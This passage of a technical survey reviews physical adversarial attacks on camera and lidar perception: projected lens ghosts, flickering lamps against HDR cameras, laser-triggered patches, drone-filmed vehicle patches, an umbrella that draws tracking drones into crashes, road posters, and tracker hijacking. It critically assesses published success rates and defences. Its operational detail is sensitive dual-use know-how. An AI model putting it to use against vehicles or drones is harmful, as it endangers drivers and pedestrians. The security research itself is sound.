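Man and colleagues first tested an attacker who has a copy of the camera but knows nothing about the classifier. This attacker shrinks a picture of the desired traffic sign to fit the ghost and projects it. The team either created a sign on a blank background or tried to change a printed sign into another. They cropped each picture to the ghost, by hand or with software, and gave the result to a classifier that distinguished eight kinds of sign.

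| Distance | Pattern size by the formula | Pattern size in the trials | Intended sign created | Sign changed as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 26 × 26 | 32 × 32 | 41% | 33% |
| 2 m | 13 × 13 | 16 × 16 | 36% | 33% |
| 3 m | 9 × 9 | 8 × 8 | 34% | 34% |
| 4 m | 6 × 6 | 4 × 4 | 15% | 10% |
| 5 m | 5 × 5 | 2 × 2 | 10% | 0% |

Random guessing among eight signs would pick the intended one about 12.5% of the time, so the results at 4 and 5 m are no better than chance, or barely better. But the trials may understate what is possible at those distances, because the patterns were coarser than the formula allows. The team halved the pattern's width with each extra metre, whereas the formula makes it inversely proportional to distance.

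The same shrunken pictures created the intended sign in 98% of tests at 1 m when the team added them to photographs digitally, compared with 41% through a real projector and camera. At 5 m, the digital rate was only 14%. Distorted colours therefore explain most of the failures close up, while a lack of detail explains most of them farther away.

A second attacker also knows the classifier and computes a pattern to fool it, accounting for the distortions of the projector and camera. The computed patterns raised success rates considerably, up to 100% at the best distances, but the paper gives the indoor results for traffic signs only in a chart. Creating a sign was still easier than changing one, because the real sign showed through the ghost and the two never lined up perfectly.

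For the outdoor test, the team put the camera on the hood of a car and the projector on the kerb, about 4 m away. The overall success rate for changing signs was 51% at dusk, in 4,000 lux of ambient light, and 42.9% at night with the headlights on. At noon, in 40,000 lux, the attack never worked. In both dimmer settings, it could turn a stop sign into any of three others, including a yield sign, every time. The overall rates were about 30% lower than indoors at the same distance, partly because the team reused the colour model fitted in the laboratory.

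Man and colleagues estimate that the projector should put about a third more light on the lens than the surroundings do. They measured a maximum of 1,200 lux from their projector at 1 m, which would fall to about 75 lux at 4 m. If they used the same equipment outdoors, the attack at dusk worked with far less light than their estimate requires. One possible explanation is that the light meter faced the sky while the camera faced the darker road.

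They suggest that a 9,000-lumen projector with a throw ratio of 100 would be bright enough on a sunny day from 1 m away. They didn't test this, and at 4 m the lens would receive only a sixteenth as much light.

The attack also worked on other cameras at short range. Against a second driving camera with a simpler lens, computed patterns created the intended sign in 75% of cases at 1 m but only 12.5% at 4 m, the same as guessing. The team hadn't fitted a colour model to this camera and couldn't switch on its automatic exposure. Against a Ring indoor security camera at 1 m, patterns of only 3 by 3 blocks changed the classifier's answer every time. That test used six pictures shown on a monitor, with ten patterns for each, and any wrong answer counted as a success.

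These trials leave out two of the hardest steps. The first is getting an object detector to find and crop the right area. Apart from a few demonstrations, such as a false stop sign that YOLOv3 detected, the trials test only a classifier. The second is tracking the camera and keeping the projector aimed at it. Man and colleagues cite other researchers' work to show that tracking is possible, but they report no trial with a moving car. They acknowledge that without accurate tracking, the attacker could inject ghosts only occasionally.

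### Coated lenses and a check for ghosts

In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) argue that GhostImage can't keep up a continuous attack because it has to be aimed at individual pixels. In their experiments, the attack was also harder to carry out against lenses with anti-reflection coatings, which most commercial cameras have. These coatings remove most ghosts but can leave a green spot directly opposite a strong white light and equally far from the centre (*r* = 1 in the formula above). A green spot may still interfere with a detector, but it can't show the colours of a stop sign.

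*Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures* (Man, Li and Gerdes, 2024) adds a defence that checks whether a ghost overlaps each detected object and compares frames over time to reduce false alarms. Its worst equal error rate was 5%, meaning it could be set to miss 5% of attacks and raise a false alarm in 5% of normal cases. A lens hood is a simpler defence, but it narrows the camera's view.

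### Bright light without a picture

An attacker can work from farther away by shining plain light into the camera instead of projecting a picture. *DoubleStar* uses two projectors against a stereo camera, which estimates distance by matching the same object in two side-by-side images. When one light looks brighter to the left lens and the other looks brighter to the right lens, the software can match them as a single object and calculate the wrong distance. The attack worked from up to 15 m away at night and 8 m by day. Each light must be aimed so that it looks brighter to one lens, but the attacker doesn't have to position a picture precisely. Because the attack targets distance estimation, these results provide little evidence about object detectors.

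Glare from a bright light can also hide an object. *SoK* (2024), a survey of image processing in autonomous vehicles, includes a test with a laser just below a stop sign, pointed at a camera 10 m away. The detector missed the sign when the camera took ordinary pictures. With high dynamic range (HDR), it found the sign with a confidence of 0.99, almost the same as without the laser. Many HDR cameras merge several exposures of different lengths, so the shorter ones can preserve detail that glare destroys in the longer ones.

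Pulsed light can disrupt this merging. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) shone a flashing lamp at HDR cameras so that some exposures received much more light than others. The merging software is designed for constant light, so the uneven exposures can make the final picture too dark, too bright or low in contrast. The attacker needs a clear line of sight, but doesn't have to place a pattern, know the detector or synchronise the lamp exactly with the camera.

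The aim can be off by several degrees. With an iPhone 16 Pro placed 2 m from the lamp, the median change in brightness was 60.6 units when the lamp pointed straight at the phone, 41.2 when it was turned 10° away and 14.7 at 30°. Distance mattered more than it does for a printed patch. The change fell to 28.9 units at 4 m and 12.6 at 8 m. In simulations that extended to 20 m, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 m.

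Ambient light is a much stricter limit. The change on the iPhone fell from about 60 units in darkness to 6 at 27 lux, which is less than a quarter of the dimmest light in the SLAP trials. In the simulated daytime scenes, brightness changed by at most about 8%, even at the shortest distance.

The effect varied by camera. Compared with a steady light of equal brightness, the flashing lamp darkened half of the iPhone's frames and a third of a Wyze security camera's frames by at least 80%. Several other cameras produced brighter pictures instead. The lamp also darkened 27% of the frames from a camera without HDR by at least half, so HDR's merging of exposures can't be the only cause. The Wyze camera switched on its own spotlight or infrared light in all ten trials with the flashing lamp and in none with the comparison lights, which suggests that it wrongly registered the scene as too dark.

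Domeke and colleagues then tested a parked car fitted with a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs OpenPilot software. They put the lamp 3 m directly in front of the device's camera. The area around a traffic cone became at least 50% darker in 23% of frames, but the areas around a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path on an empty road and a red one when an object blocked it, but it displayed neither while the lamp was flashing.

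The researchers couldn't see what happened inside OpenPilot, and they say the test doesn't establish that object detection failed. Someone standing 3 m in front of a car with a flashing lamp is an obvious obstacle. The result is more relevant to a fixed security camera at night than to a moving car. Cameras that capture their whole brightness range in one exposure, rather than several in succession, should resist the attack.

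### A laser that triggers a printed patch

Another approach uses light only to activate a printed patch. In *L-HAWK* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues computed patches 60 cm square that have little effect on their own but mislead a detector when a coloured stripe crosses them in the image. The attacker creates the stripe by aiming a flickering laser at the lens of a camera that records its image row by row. The attacker can therefore leave a patch by the road and activate it for one chosen car.

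The light doesn't have to carry any detail, but it still has to hit the lens. In one test, the laser spot was 1.2 cm across and the lens 0.5 cm, so the spot could be up to 3.5 mm off centre and still cover the whole lens. If the spot stayed that size at 50 m, the pointing error could be no more than 0.004°, which is less than a ghost pattern allows at 10 m. However, a laser beam widens with distance, which makes the lens easier to hit but weakens the light. A spot that covers only part of the lens still produces a stripe, though a fainter one.

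The paper's main result is a 91.9% success rate for hiding and creating objects with the laser 50 m from the car. The patch was much closer, and the car drove toward it from 15 m away to 1 m away. In a separate test with a parked car, a patch meant to create a false stop sign had almost no effect beyond 12 m. That is less than the braking distance from 50 km/h, so a car at that speed would detect the false sign too late to stop before reaching it.

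The 91.9% is also an average over the best 50 consecutive frames of each drive. Fifty frames last about 1.7 seconds, in which the car, moving at 5 km/h, covers 2.3 m. Against YOLOv3, the false object appeared in all of the best 50 frames but in only 45.3% of the best 150. Against Faster R-CNN, the figures were 50% and 16.7%.

Tests at higher speeds are more informative because they include every frame between 15 m and 1 m from the patch. The table compares their results with separate trials that measured how often the laser hit its target.

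| Speed | Object hidden | False object created | Object's class changed | Laser on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 100% | 85.3% | 69.3% | 92.0% |
| 20 km/h | 100% | 76.0% | 61.3% | 65.3% |
| 30 km/h | 92.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | Not tested |
| 40 km/h | 90.0% | 56.7% | 43.3% | Not tested |
| 50 km/h | 84.0% | 52.0% | 32.0% | Not tested |

The number of frames falls from 150 at 10 km/h to 25 at 50 km/h, about what a single drive would produce at each speed, so the percentages at high speed are rough. At 50 km/h, 84% is 21 of 25 frames.

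At 20 km/h, the attack hid the object in every frame, but the laser was on target only 65.3% of the time in the aiming trials, possibly because the set-ups differed. In the attack tests, the laser was 35 m beyond the patch, so the car stayed at least 36 m from the laser and its bearing from the laser changed slowly. In the aiming trials, the car started 50 m away and drove towards the equipment, which makes it harder to track at the end. Liu and colleagues aimed by hand, with the laser attached to a telescope on a tripod. They conclude that aiming this way is feasible even at high speed, but they didn't measure it above 20 km/h.

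The attacker also needs a camera of the same model and detailed knowledge of the detector. A patch that worked on one detector often failed on another. For example, the false object computed for YOLOv3 appeared in none of the frames when Faster R-CNN processed the same video. Attacks that hid a sign transferred much better, succeeding in at least 68% of the best 50 frames for every pair of detectors, perhaps because the coloured stripe itself obscures the sign.

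## Outdoor trials with drones and moving vehicles

Lovisotto and colleagues tested their projections on a road with the projector and sign fixed in place and the car following a planned route. An attacker will rarely have that much control. The camera may be on a drone at an unknown height, the target may drive through dust and shade, and the attacker's equipment may have to move too. Only a few trials have included any of these complications.

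### A Jeep filmed from a drone

RAND, an American research organisation, tested printed patches by filming them from a drone. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial for a military audience, and *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details. The drone followed a Jeep around a property in the Californian desert at heights of up to 400 feet (122 m). The team fixed patches to the Jeep or laid them on the ground along its route. The main patches were 4 feet (1.2 m) square. The drone filmed 22 sequences, mostly from 400 feet and all but one at 1080p (1920 by 1080 pixels). Glare, dust and trees sometimes obscured the Jeep or distorted the colours of the patches.

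The team tested three versions of the detector Faster R-CNN, trained on satellite images, aircraft images, and drone images of a Humvee military vehicle in a desert. With complete knowledge of each model, the team computed two patches for it, 160 and 320 pixels square. Before printing the patches, they pasted them into each detector's test images. The table gives mean average precision and then mean average recall, which measures how many of the real objects the detector finds, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

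| Pasted patch | Satellite detector | Aircraft detector | Humvee detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| Random pattern, 320 pixels | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| Computed pattern, 160 pixels | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.19 / 0.49 | 0.14 / 0.74 |
| Computed pattern, 320 pixels | 0.02 / 0.03 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.73 |

Zhang and colleagues summarise this as a fall in detection rates to nearly zero. Average precision did fall that far, but it falls when a detector reports false objects as well as when it misses real ones. The Humvee detector's recall barely changed, so it still found the Humvee about as often as before, but it also reported many false ones. The satellite detector was already poor. Only the aircraft detector's results in the table clearly show real vehicles disappearing.

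The two publications describe the printed patches' results differently. Zhang and colleagues say that the patches interfered with detection until the drone rose above about 100 feet (30 m), where the camera could no longer distinguish the patterns clearly. Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended. The intended effect was to fill the patch with false detections and suppress real ones nearby. The difference seems to lie in what counts as an effect. In the RAND report's example from 100 feet, detectors drew two boxes on the Jeep instead of one, so the Jeep was still detected. The 100-foot figure is therefore the limit of a small disturbance, not the range of a working attack. Neither publication gives a success rate for each height.

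The team checked for simple mistakes. Close-up phone photographs of the patches produced false detections, while a photograph of a blank wall produced none. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked. But a phone photograph of the Jeep with several patches attached produced no false detections on the patches, so they failed even at close range once they were on the vehicle.

### Why the printed patches failed

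Hartnett and colleagues suspect that the main problem was the patch's size. Each pixel in the satellite pictures covers 30 cm of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents an object 48 m across. The team printed it 1.2 m across, about one-fortieth of that width.

The patch then appeared even smaller in the camera's image. With the earlier example camera, which has a 60-degree field of view, pointing straight down, a 1.2 m patch is about 66 pixels wide from 100 feet and 17 from 400 feet. The camera would have to be about 42 feet away for the patch to reach its original 160 pixels. In one digital test, a patch shrunk to 89.5% of its size lost all its effect. If a printed patch with the same tolerance worked best from 100 feet, it would stop working by 112 feet.

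The attackers partly caused this sensitivity by computing all but one of the patches without expectation over transformation, which earlier studies had found essential. They computed the exception, a patch for the satellite detector, at sizes from half to double the original, but it did no better. However, with the example camera, even that range of sizes covers distances only up to about 83 feet, and most of the footage came from 400 feet. The trial therefore mostly tested patches at sizes the attackers had not computed them for.

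Even a better attacker would be limited, because a patch 17 pixels wide can't show much of a pattern. Zhang and colleagues conclude that patches might have to be as large as football fields to work from realistic surveillance distances. That fits the satellite detector, since 48 m is about the width of an American football field. But it doesn't apply to every high-altitude camera, because the patch size needed depends on how many centimetres of ground each pixel covers, which depends on the lens as well as the height. With a long enough lens, a camera on an aircraft at 25,000 feet could capture the Jeep, and a patch on its roof, in as much detail as the drone did from 100 feet.

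The attacker also can't choose the height, lens or angle of view. A defender can exploit this by running the detector on several resized copies of each picture, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, since a patch that depends on one size is unlikely to fool the detector on every copy.

Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the trial. They used one attack method, spent at most eight hours training each detector, and judged some of the results by eye. They also note that a patch that attracts false detections is an odd choice for a vehicle you want to hide, but they put it on the Jeep so that it could be carried past many different backgrounds.

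### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues add a calculation to show that even an excellent patch would not hide a vehicle from video for long. Suppose that it fools the detector in 99% of frames. The detector then finds the vehicle in one frame out of 100 on average, and at 30 frames per second,

$$\frac{1}{(1-0.99)\times 30} \approx 3.3\ \text{seconds}$$

pass between detections. The report says this is enough for a clever algorithm to follow the vehicle. The 99% is an assumption, far above anything the printed patches achieved.

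According to a note, the calculation also assumes that errors are uncorrelated. As with majority voting, that assumption fails for real video, where misses tend to cluster in neighbouring frames.

Correlation between frames bunches the detections together, but the average stays at 18 per minute because the patch still works in 99% of frames overall. The table uses a simple model in which the chance of a detection depends only on whether the detector found the vehicle in the previous frame.

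| Average length of a run of detections | Average time from one run to the next | Chance of no detection in 10 seconds | Chance of no detection in a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 frame (uncorrelated) | 3.3 s | 5% | Almost zero |
| 10 frames | 33 s | 73% | 16% |
| 30 frames | 100 s | 90% | 54% |

The figure of 3.3 seconds is optimistic for the defender because detections can come in runs. If each run lasts a second, the vehicle has a better than even chance of going undetected for a full minute of video. In the most extreme case, the detector could find it for 36 consecutive seconds of every hour and miss it the rest of the time.

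Bunching also helps the defender. A vehicle at 50 km/h travels 46 m in 3.3 seconds, and software that receives isolated detections 46 m apart has to determine whether they are the same vehicle or a series of false alarms. Ten detections in a row are much stronger evidence of a real vehicle. Bunching helps an attacker who is trying to cross a short gap unseen, but probably not one who wants to stay hidden for an hour.

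The success rate matters more in practice. At 30 frames per second, a patch that works in 60% of frames still leaves an average of 12 detections per second. Even if these detections come in runs of 30 frames, a new run starts every 2.5 seconds on average.

### An umbrella that pulls a drone closer

Many consumer drones can follow a person automatically, and their cameras are much closer to their targets than RAND's was. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked such drones with a patterned umbrella. They wanted to make the drone fly towards the person it was following until it crashed or came close enough to catch.

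The drone's tracker draws a box around the person in each frame. The flight software turns the drone to keep the box in the centre of the picture, and moves it forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. If the umbrella makes the tracker draw a smaller box, the software reacts as if the person had moved away, and flies closer until the box has grown back to its original size. The drone ends up at a distance of

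$$d = \lambda\, r\, d_0$$

where *d*<sub>0</sub> is the starting distance, *r* is the width of the false box divided by the width of the umbrella, and *λ* is the size of the umbrella divided by the size of the person. If the umbrella is as large as the person and the tracker's box covers half its width, the drone halves its distance.

With a fixed *r*, the drone stops there. Bringing it from 12 m to 0.5 m would require shrinking the box to about 4% of the umbrella's width, which is hard to do from 12 m. Xie and colleagues instead computed a pattern of nested shapes. As the drone approaches, its camera picks up finer detail and the tracker locks onto a smaller shape, which draws the drone closer still. Approaching usually takes a camera out of the range where a patch works, but here it strengthens the attack.

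The drone also does much of the aiming by keeping its camera pointed at the person, who only has to point the umbrella back at the drone. While computing the pattern, the team allowed for errors of up to 5° up, down and to each side in the umbrella's direction, and up to 20° in the pattern's rotation. The umbrella may tolerate larger errors.

In outdoor videos filmed with a phone at 4K (3840 by 2160 pixels), the pattern worked well up to 20 m and showed some effect at 30 to 40 m. RAND's results are closer to these when the distances are converted to pixels. If the umbrella is 1 m wide and the phone also has a 60-degree view, the umbrella is 166 pixels across from 20 m and 83 from 40 m. RAND's patch would have been 66 pixels across from 100 feet, where it still had a slight effect, and 17 from 400 feet, where it had none.

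Xie and colleagues then tested whether the drone would close the distance, using a drone they had built and trackers whose workings they knew completely. For safety, someone carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, until the box returned to its original size. They tried each pattern from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 m, with a person and place that had also appeared in the training videos.

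| Pattern | Ended within 9 m (net-gun range) | Ended within 6 m | Ended within 0.5 m (crash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, four trackers | 100% | 85.7% to 100% | 0% |
| Nested, two trackers | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first column is weak evidence because, if the seven starts were a metre apart, four were already within 9 m. The last column is much stronger evidence, because only the nested patterns brought the drone all the way in. But the drone was carried by hand, so the test left out wind, tilting and the delay before a drone in flight responds.

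The team also tried the attack on three commercial drones in flight, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, without knowing how their trackers worked. The demonstrations ended with drones captured or crashed. In one recording, the Mini 4 Pro was 5.3 m up, moving forward at 5 m/s and descending at 2.5 m/s. These trials tested the general idea of shrinking the box rather than the nested pattern, which depends heavily on the tracker. Averaged over strict and lenient criteria, nested patterns succeeded in 4.0% of frames on trackers they had not been computed for. Ordinary patterns, one of which looked roughly like a standing person, succeeded in 13.1%.

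A printed photograph of the person also works if the attacker knows the scene in advance. It averaged 36.0% by the same measure, compared with 53.6% for the nested patterns. With a new person in a new place, the photograph's score fell to 12.6% and the nested patterns' score to 34.0%. Computing the patterns therefore helps a lot when someone doesn't know where a drone will start following them.

### Posters on the road

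For *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used a drone to photograph road surfaces from above so that they could compute posters that look like asphalt. The posters, each 2 by 4 m, lie flat on the road and are meant to make an approaching car's detector report a vehicle that isn't there. The detectors estimate where objects are in three dimensions, so a false vehicle gets a position on the road ahead.

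In digital tests, the team adjusted each poster to its scene and put it 7 to 10 m in front of the car. Against one detector, a false vehicle appeared within 2 m of the poster's centre in 62.6% of attempts, and within half a metre in 23.3%. Without the adjustment, the rate within 2 m was 23.4%.

A flat picture of a real car sometimes worked almost as well as the computed poster. Against one detector, the picture succeeded in 45.1% of attempts, compared with 49.1% for the poster. The poster is harder for a driver to notice, but an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed could use the picture and avoid having to compute a poster.

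For the physical test, they trained a detector for their own camera and printed a poster on cheap banner fabric.

| Condition | False vehicle reported | Frames |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 49.4% | 344 |
| Part of the poster covered | 43.8% | 210 |
| Wrinkled poster | 40.2% | 256 |
| Shade | 28.3% | 276 |
| Indoors | 19.5% | 292 |

The poster worked better in sunlight, which washes out most projected images. Wrinkles and partial covering weakened the attack less than shade did, probably because a poster this large contains more of the pattern than the attack requires. The attacker knew the detector, so these rates may not apply to a commercial car.

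Short range also limits an attack less when it creates a false obstacle than when it hides a real one. A car that detects a real pedestrian only at 10 m may be unable to stop, but a car that brakes suddenly for a false obstacle can cause a crash at any distance from it. Still, a car at 50 km/h travels from 10 m to 7 m away in only about 0.2 seconds, or six or seven frames at 30 frames per second. At the sunlit rate, the detector would report the false vehicle in about three of those frames.

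### Projecting onto a moving scene

*Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) describes AttrackZone, which projects patterns onto the surroundings to push a tracker's box off its target. Unlike a poster, a projector can change its pattern in response to what the camera sees. Moving the box around the car ahead out of the lane may make the software treat the road as clear, while moving a box into the lane may make the car brake unnecessarily.

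The attacker needs a camera with nearly the same view as the victim's, and a map of which surfaces can take a projection, such as a wall or the back of a truck but not the sky or glass. The attack is designed to get this map from a lidar or a stereo camera. It computes a pattern for those surfaces only, and the attacker projects the pattern from a nearby car or drone. In the real-world trials, the team had no lidar and marked the surfaces by hand.

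They ran the street trials at night on quiet residential roads, using a small portable projector and a truck or saloon car driving ahead of the victim's car. One trial with prepared patterns instead used a security camera watching a door. Patterns prepared in advance for a known route played at 30 frames per second, while those computed live from what the attacker's camera saw changed only about 2.5 times per second. The team tested every recording on three related trackers, so the table gives ranges.

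| Tracker used to compute the patterns | Prepared: attacks | Prepared: success | Live: attacks | Live: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaSiamRPN | 9 | 88.9% to 100% | 6 | 66.7% to 88.3% |
| SiamRPN | 9 | 77.8% to 100% | 11 | 72.7% to 100% |
| DaSiamRPN+ | 9 | 71.4% to 100% | 5 | 60% to 80% |

The average success rates, 89% for prepared patterns and 80.8% for live ones, are imprecise because they come from about 50 recordings in all. Eight successes out of nine, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 52% to almost 100%. Some of the percentages also don't match the stated numbers of attacks. Six attacks can't produce a rate of 88.3%, and nine can't produce 71.4%, which is five out of seven.

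Half of the failures with prepared patterns happened because other light, such as the tail lights of the car ahead, washed the pattern out. The rest happened because the scene changed after the team prepared the pattern, for example when another car drove past. Live patterns are meant to account for such changes, but each one stays up for 0.4 seconds. At 30 km/h, the victim's car travels 3.3 m in that time, so the walls and signs that carry the pattern shift in the camera's view before the next one appears. The car ahead shifts much less because it is travelling at a similar speed.

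AttrackZone needs less precise alignment than a pattern that has to fit a stop sign. In successful attacks, the projection covered about 62% of the victim camera's picture on average, so no single cell had to land on a particular spot. Covering that much of the view also means lighting up much of the street. Most attacks took 10 to 100 frames (0.3 to 3 seconds) to move the bounding box, and the projector had to keep working throughout.

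These trials counted an attack as successful if the tracker's box moved far enough in the recorded video. No car braked or steered in response. The trackers also ran without the rest of a driving system. In a full system, a detector might find the car again, or a lidar might show that it had never moved. Muller and colleagues acknowledge that a lidar would still register the car.

They also say that a daytime attack would need a much more powerful projector, and that flat, open country may have almost no surfaces to project onto. Xie and colleagues chose an umbrella over a projector partly for these reasons, since drones usually follow people outdoors in good light.

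### Keeping a laser on a moving car

None of these trials required anyone to hit a small sensor on a moving car. Lidar researchers have made more progress on that problem. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes an early attempt that used an ordinary camera to find the lidar and a small robotic turret to point the laser, which worked at speeds of up to 5 km/h. In a 2023 test by Jin and colleagues, someone aimed the laser by hand from a vehicle driving alongside the target, so the two barely moved relative to each other.

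Suzuki and colleagues kept their lasers on a car approaching at 35 km/h from about 45 m away.

| Trial | Speed relative to the laser | Greatest range | Width of each beam | Aiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *You Can't See Me* | Up to 5 km/h | 10 m | 2.5 cm | Automatic, with an ordinary camera |
| Jin and colleagues | About zero | 15 m | 8 cm | By hand |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Up to 35 km/h | 45 m | 60 cm | Automatic, with an infrared camera |

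Two changes account for most of the improvement. First, the team located the lidar by the infrared pulses it constantly sends out instead of by its shape, which fills only a few pixels beyond 20 m. They fitted a webcam with a filter that blocks nearly all other light, so the lidar appeared as a bright spot on a dark picture. The spot flickers because the lidar scans in all directions about ten times a second, so the software combines three frames to make sure of catching it. Second, the team put two of the widened beams side by side.

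The attack floods the lidar with laser pulses so that real objects disappear from its measurements. The lasers stood 2 m from the edge of the lane, and a pedestrian stood 5 m in front of them. At 35 km/h, the detector processing the lidar data missed the pedestrian in 92.9% of frames, including every frame taken from more than 10 m away. At 10 km/h, it missed the pedestrian in 94.4% of frames.

The turret does most of its turning at the end, as the earlier angular speeds suggest. If the lidar passes 3.5 m to the side of the laser, the turret has to turn by only 6° in 2.7 seconds while the car drives from 45 m to 19 m, its stopping distance at that speed. Over the remaining 19 m, it has to turn by another 80° in about 2 seconds. The system performs poorly within 10 m, partly for this reason and partly because a nearby pedestrian produces many more lidar points to remove. This may not matter,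 since by then the car can no longer stop in time. The system also performs poorly at 50 km/h and above, because its camera records only 30 frames per second and the software takes time to process them.

Attackers can also make aiming easier by using radio waves, which spread more than a laser beam. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes disrupting a lidar with an antenna that the attacker holds inside a car. In tests with the target moving at less than 10 km/h, the attack hid objects more than 80% of the time, but only from within 4 m. An attacker driving close behind the target has to cope with vibration and a changing distance, while one at another angle has to keep turning the antenna.

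### From lidar to cameras

A turret that can track a roof-mounted sensor at 35 km/h can also track a camera lens, with the same limits on speed and close range. It would probably do better than the hand-aimed telescope that Liu and colleagues used against cameras, which kept the laser on target only 65.3% of the time at 20 km/h.

Finding the lens is harder because a camera sends out no light for the attacker to follow. The tracking system would have to recognise the camera by its appearance, which failed at long range for lidar. If the car has a lidar, the system could follow that instead and aim a fixed distance away from it, but the distance between the lidar and the lens changes in the attacker's view as the car approaches and turns. The lenses are also often behind a windscreen and face forwards, while many lidars sit in the open on the roof and scan all the way round.

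The required precision differs even more. A 60 cm beam allows a pointing error of 0.38° at 45 m. That would be accurate enough to dazzle a camera with plain light, but placing a chosen pattern in a ghost from 10 m takes an accuracy of about 0.007° by the earlier calculation, which is about fifty times finer. The lidar attack needs no pattern, only enough pulses at the right wavelength.

Widening the beam also takes more power against a camera than against a lidar. A lidar is built to detect faint reflections of its own laser, so the attack works even when the light is spread thinly. Light aimed at a camera has to be bright enough to stand out from the rest of the scene. Liu and colleagues used a 1.2 cm spot in one test, and widening it to a 60 cm circle would take 2,500 times as much power to keep it equally bright at the lens.

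## Tests on complete driving systems and commercial cameras

A car may still stop when its detector misses an object or sign. A tracker retains an object through frames in which the detector fails, some cars store a sign until they have passed it, and a map or lidar may contradict the camera. These safeguards mostly help against attacks that hide things. Tracking and stored signs can also prolong an attack that creates a false object, because the system may retain the object after the image that caused it is gone.

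An alarm or a licence plate reader may act on a single detection. Suppose a pattern hides a car in 95% of frames, each independent of the others, and the car is in view for 30 frames. The camera would still detect the car at least once 79% of the time.

### Where the 98% requirement comes from

Papers on the security of driving systems often say that an attack must succeed at least 98% of the time over 60 consecutive frames to have any effect. The figure comes from *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019), which studied a common type of tracker. This tracker predicts where each object will be in the next frame and matches the prediction to a new detection box that overlaps it enough. It starts following an object after *H* consecutive detections and drops it after *R* consecutive frames without a match.

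Jia and colleagues took their main values from a 2018 paper that recommends setting *R* to two seconds of video and *H* to a fifth of a second. At 30 frames per second, *R* is 60 frames and *H* is 6. An attack that fools the detector in 59 of 60 frames (98.3%) but fails in the 60th doesn't remove the object.

The detector must therefore miss the object in 60 consecutive frames. If frames were independent, an attack that succeeded on 98% of them would succeed throughout a given run of 60 only 30% of the time. To have a 90% chance, it would need to succeed on 99.8% of frames. Misses cluster in real video, so a lower overall rate can be enough if the frames where the attack fails all fall outside the run that matters.

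The figure also applies only to trackers that wait 60 frames, and Jia and colleagues say that deployed systems usually wait for fewer. In their 2023 simulation study, Wang and colleagues list 6 frames for Baidu Apollo and 5 for Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems. At 30 frames per second, a pattern that works in 60% of independent frames would take 1.7 seconds on average to produce six misses in a row, but would practically never produce 60. Apollo then needs four consecutive detections to start following the object again, which would take about two more seconds on average.

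### Patterns designed around the braking distance

In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the car stopped at every altered sign because the attacks worked mostly at distances too great to affect braking. The researchers then designed a method, SysAdv, to make the same attacks work at the distances where the car decides whether to brake.

SysAdv changes how the attacker averages over viewing conditions. Earlier attacks gave every apparent size of the sign equal weight, but a car approaching at constant speed records many more frames in which the sign is small. The number of frames in which the sign is *s* pixels wide is proportional to

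$$\frac{\eta f W}{v s^{2}}$$

where *η* is the frame rate, *v* is the car's speed, and *f* and *W* are again the focal length in pixels and the width of the sign. SysAdv weights sizes by 1/*s*² to match. It also ignores distances shorter than the braking distance, where a detection comes too late, and distances at which the detector can't see the sign anyway.

Each figure in the table shows how often the simulated car ran the stop sign in ten runs. RP₂ is the method of Eykholt and colleagues, and FTE is an attack from 2022. The attacker knew the detector in each case.

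| Attack and detector | Speed | Original pattern | With SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The attack worked better at higher speeds. At 35 mph the car needs about 20 m to brake, and the pattern for YOLOv5 hid the sign in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 m. At 25 mph the car can start braking closer to the sign, and between 10 and 15 m the same pattern hid it in only 4% of frames. The car stopped in every run at this speed until the team smoothed the pattern, which raised the violation rate to 10%.

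SysAdv was less sensitive to the tracker's settings than the original attack was. Across three settings and two braking strengths at 35 mph, the car ran the stop sign in about 98% of runs with SysAdv and 18% without it. In a similar test with a patterned T-shirt, the car hit the pedestrian in 82% of runs with SysAdv and 47% without it.

The simulation deleted detections at random to match the miss rates measured on real video. Real misses tend to cluster more than random ones, so the simulation may understate how often a tracker would lose the sign.

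### Moving the box instead of hiding the object

Jia and colleagues also proposed tracker hijacking, an attack that doesn't need a long run of misses. For one or a few frames, the patch suppresses the box around the car ahead and creates a similar box slightly to one side. The false box overlaps the car's predicted position enough to match it, so the tracker calculates that the car is moving sideways. When the true box returns, the track has drifted too far to match it. The false track can then continue for up to *R* frames, while the real car goes untracked for *H* frames.

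An attacker can use this to make the car ahead appear to be outside the lane, which may cause a collision, or to make a parked car appear to be in the lane, which may cause an emergency stop. AttrackZone used a projector for a similar attack, but against single-object trackers.

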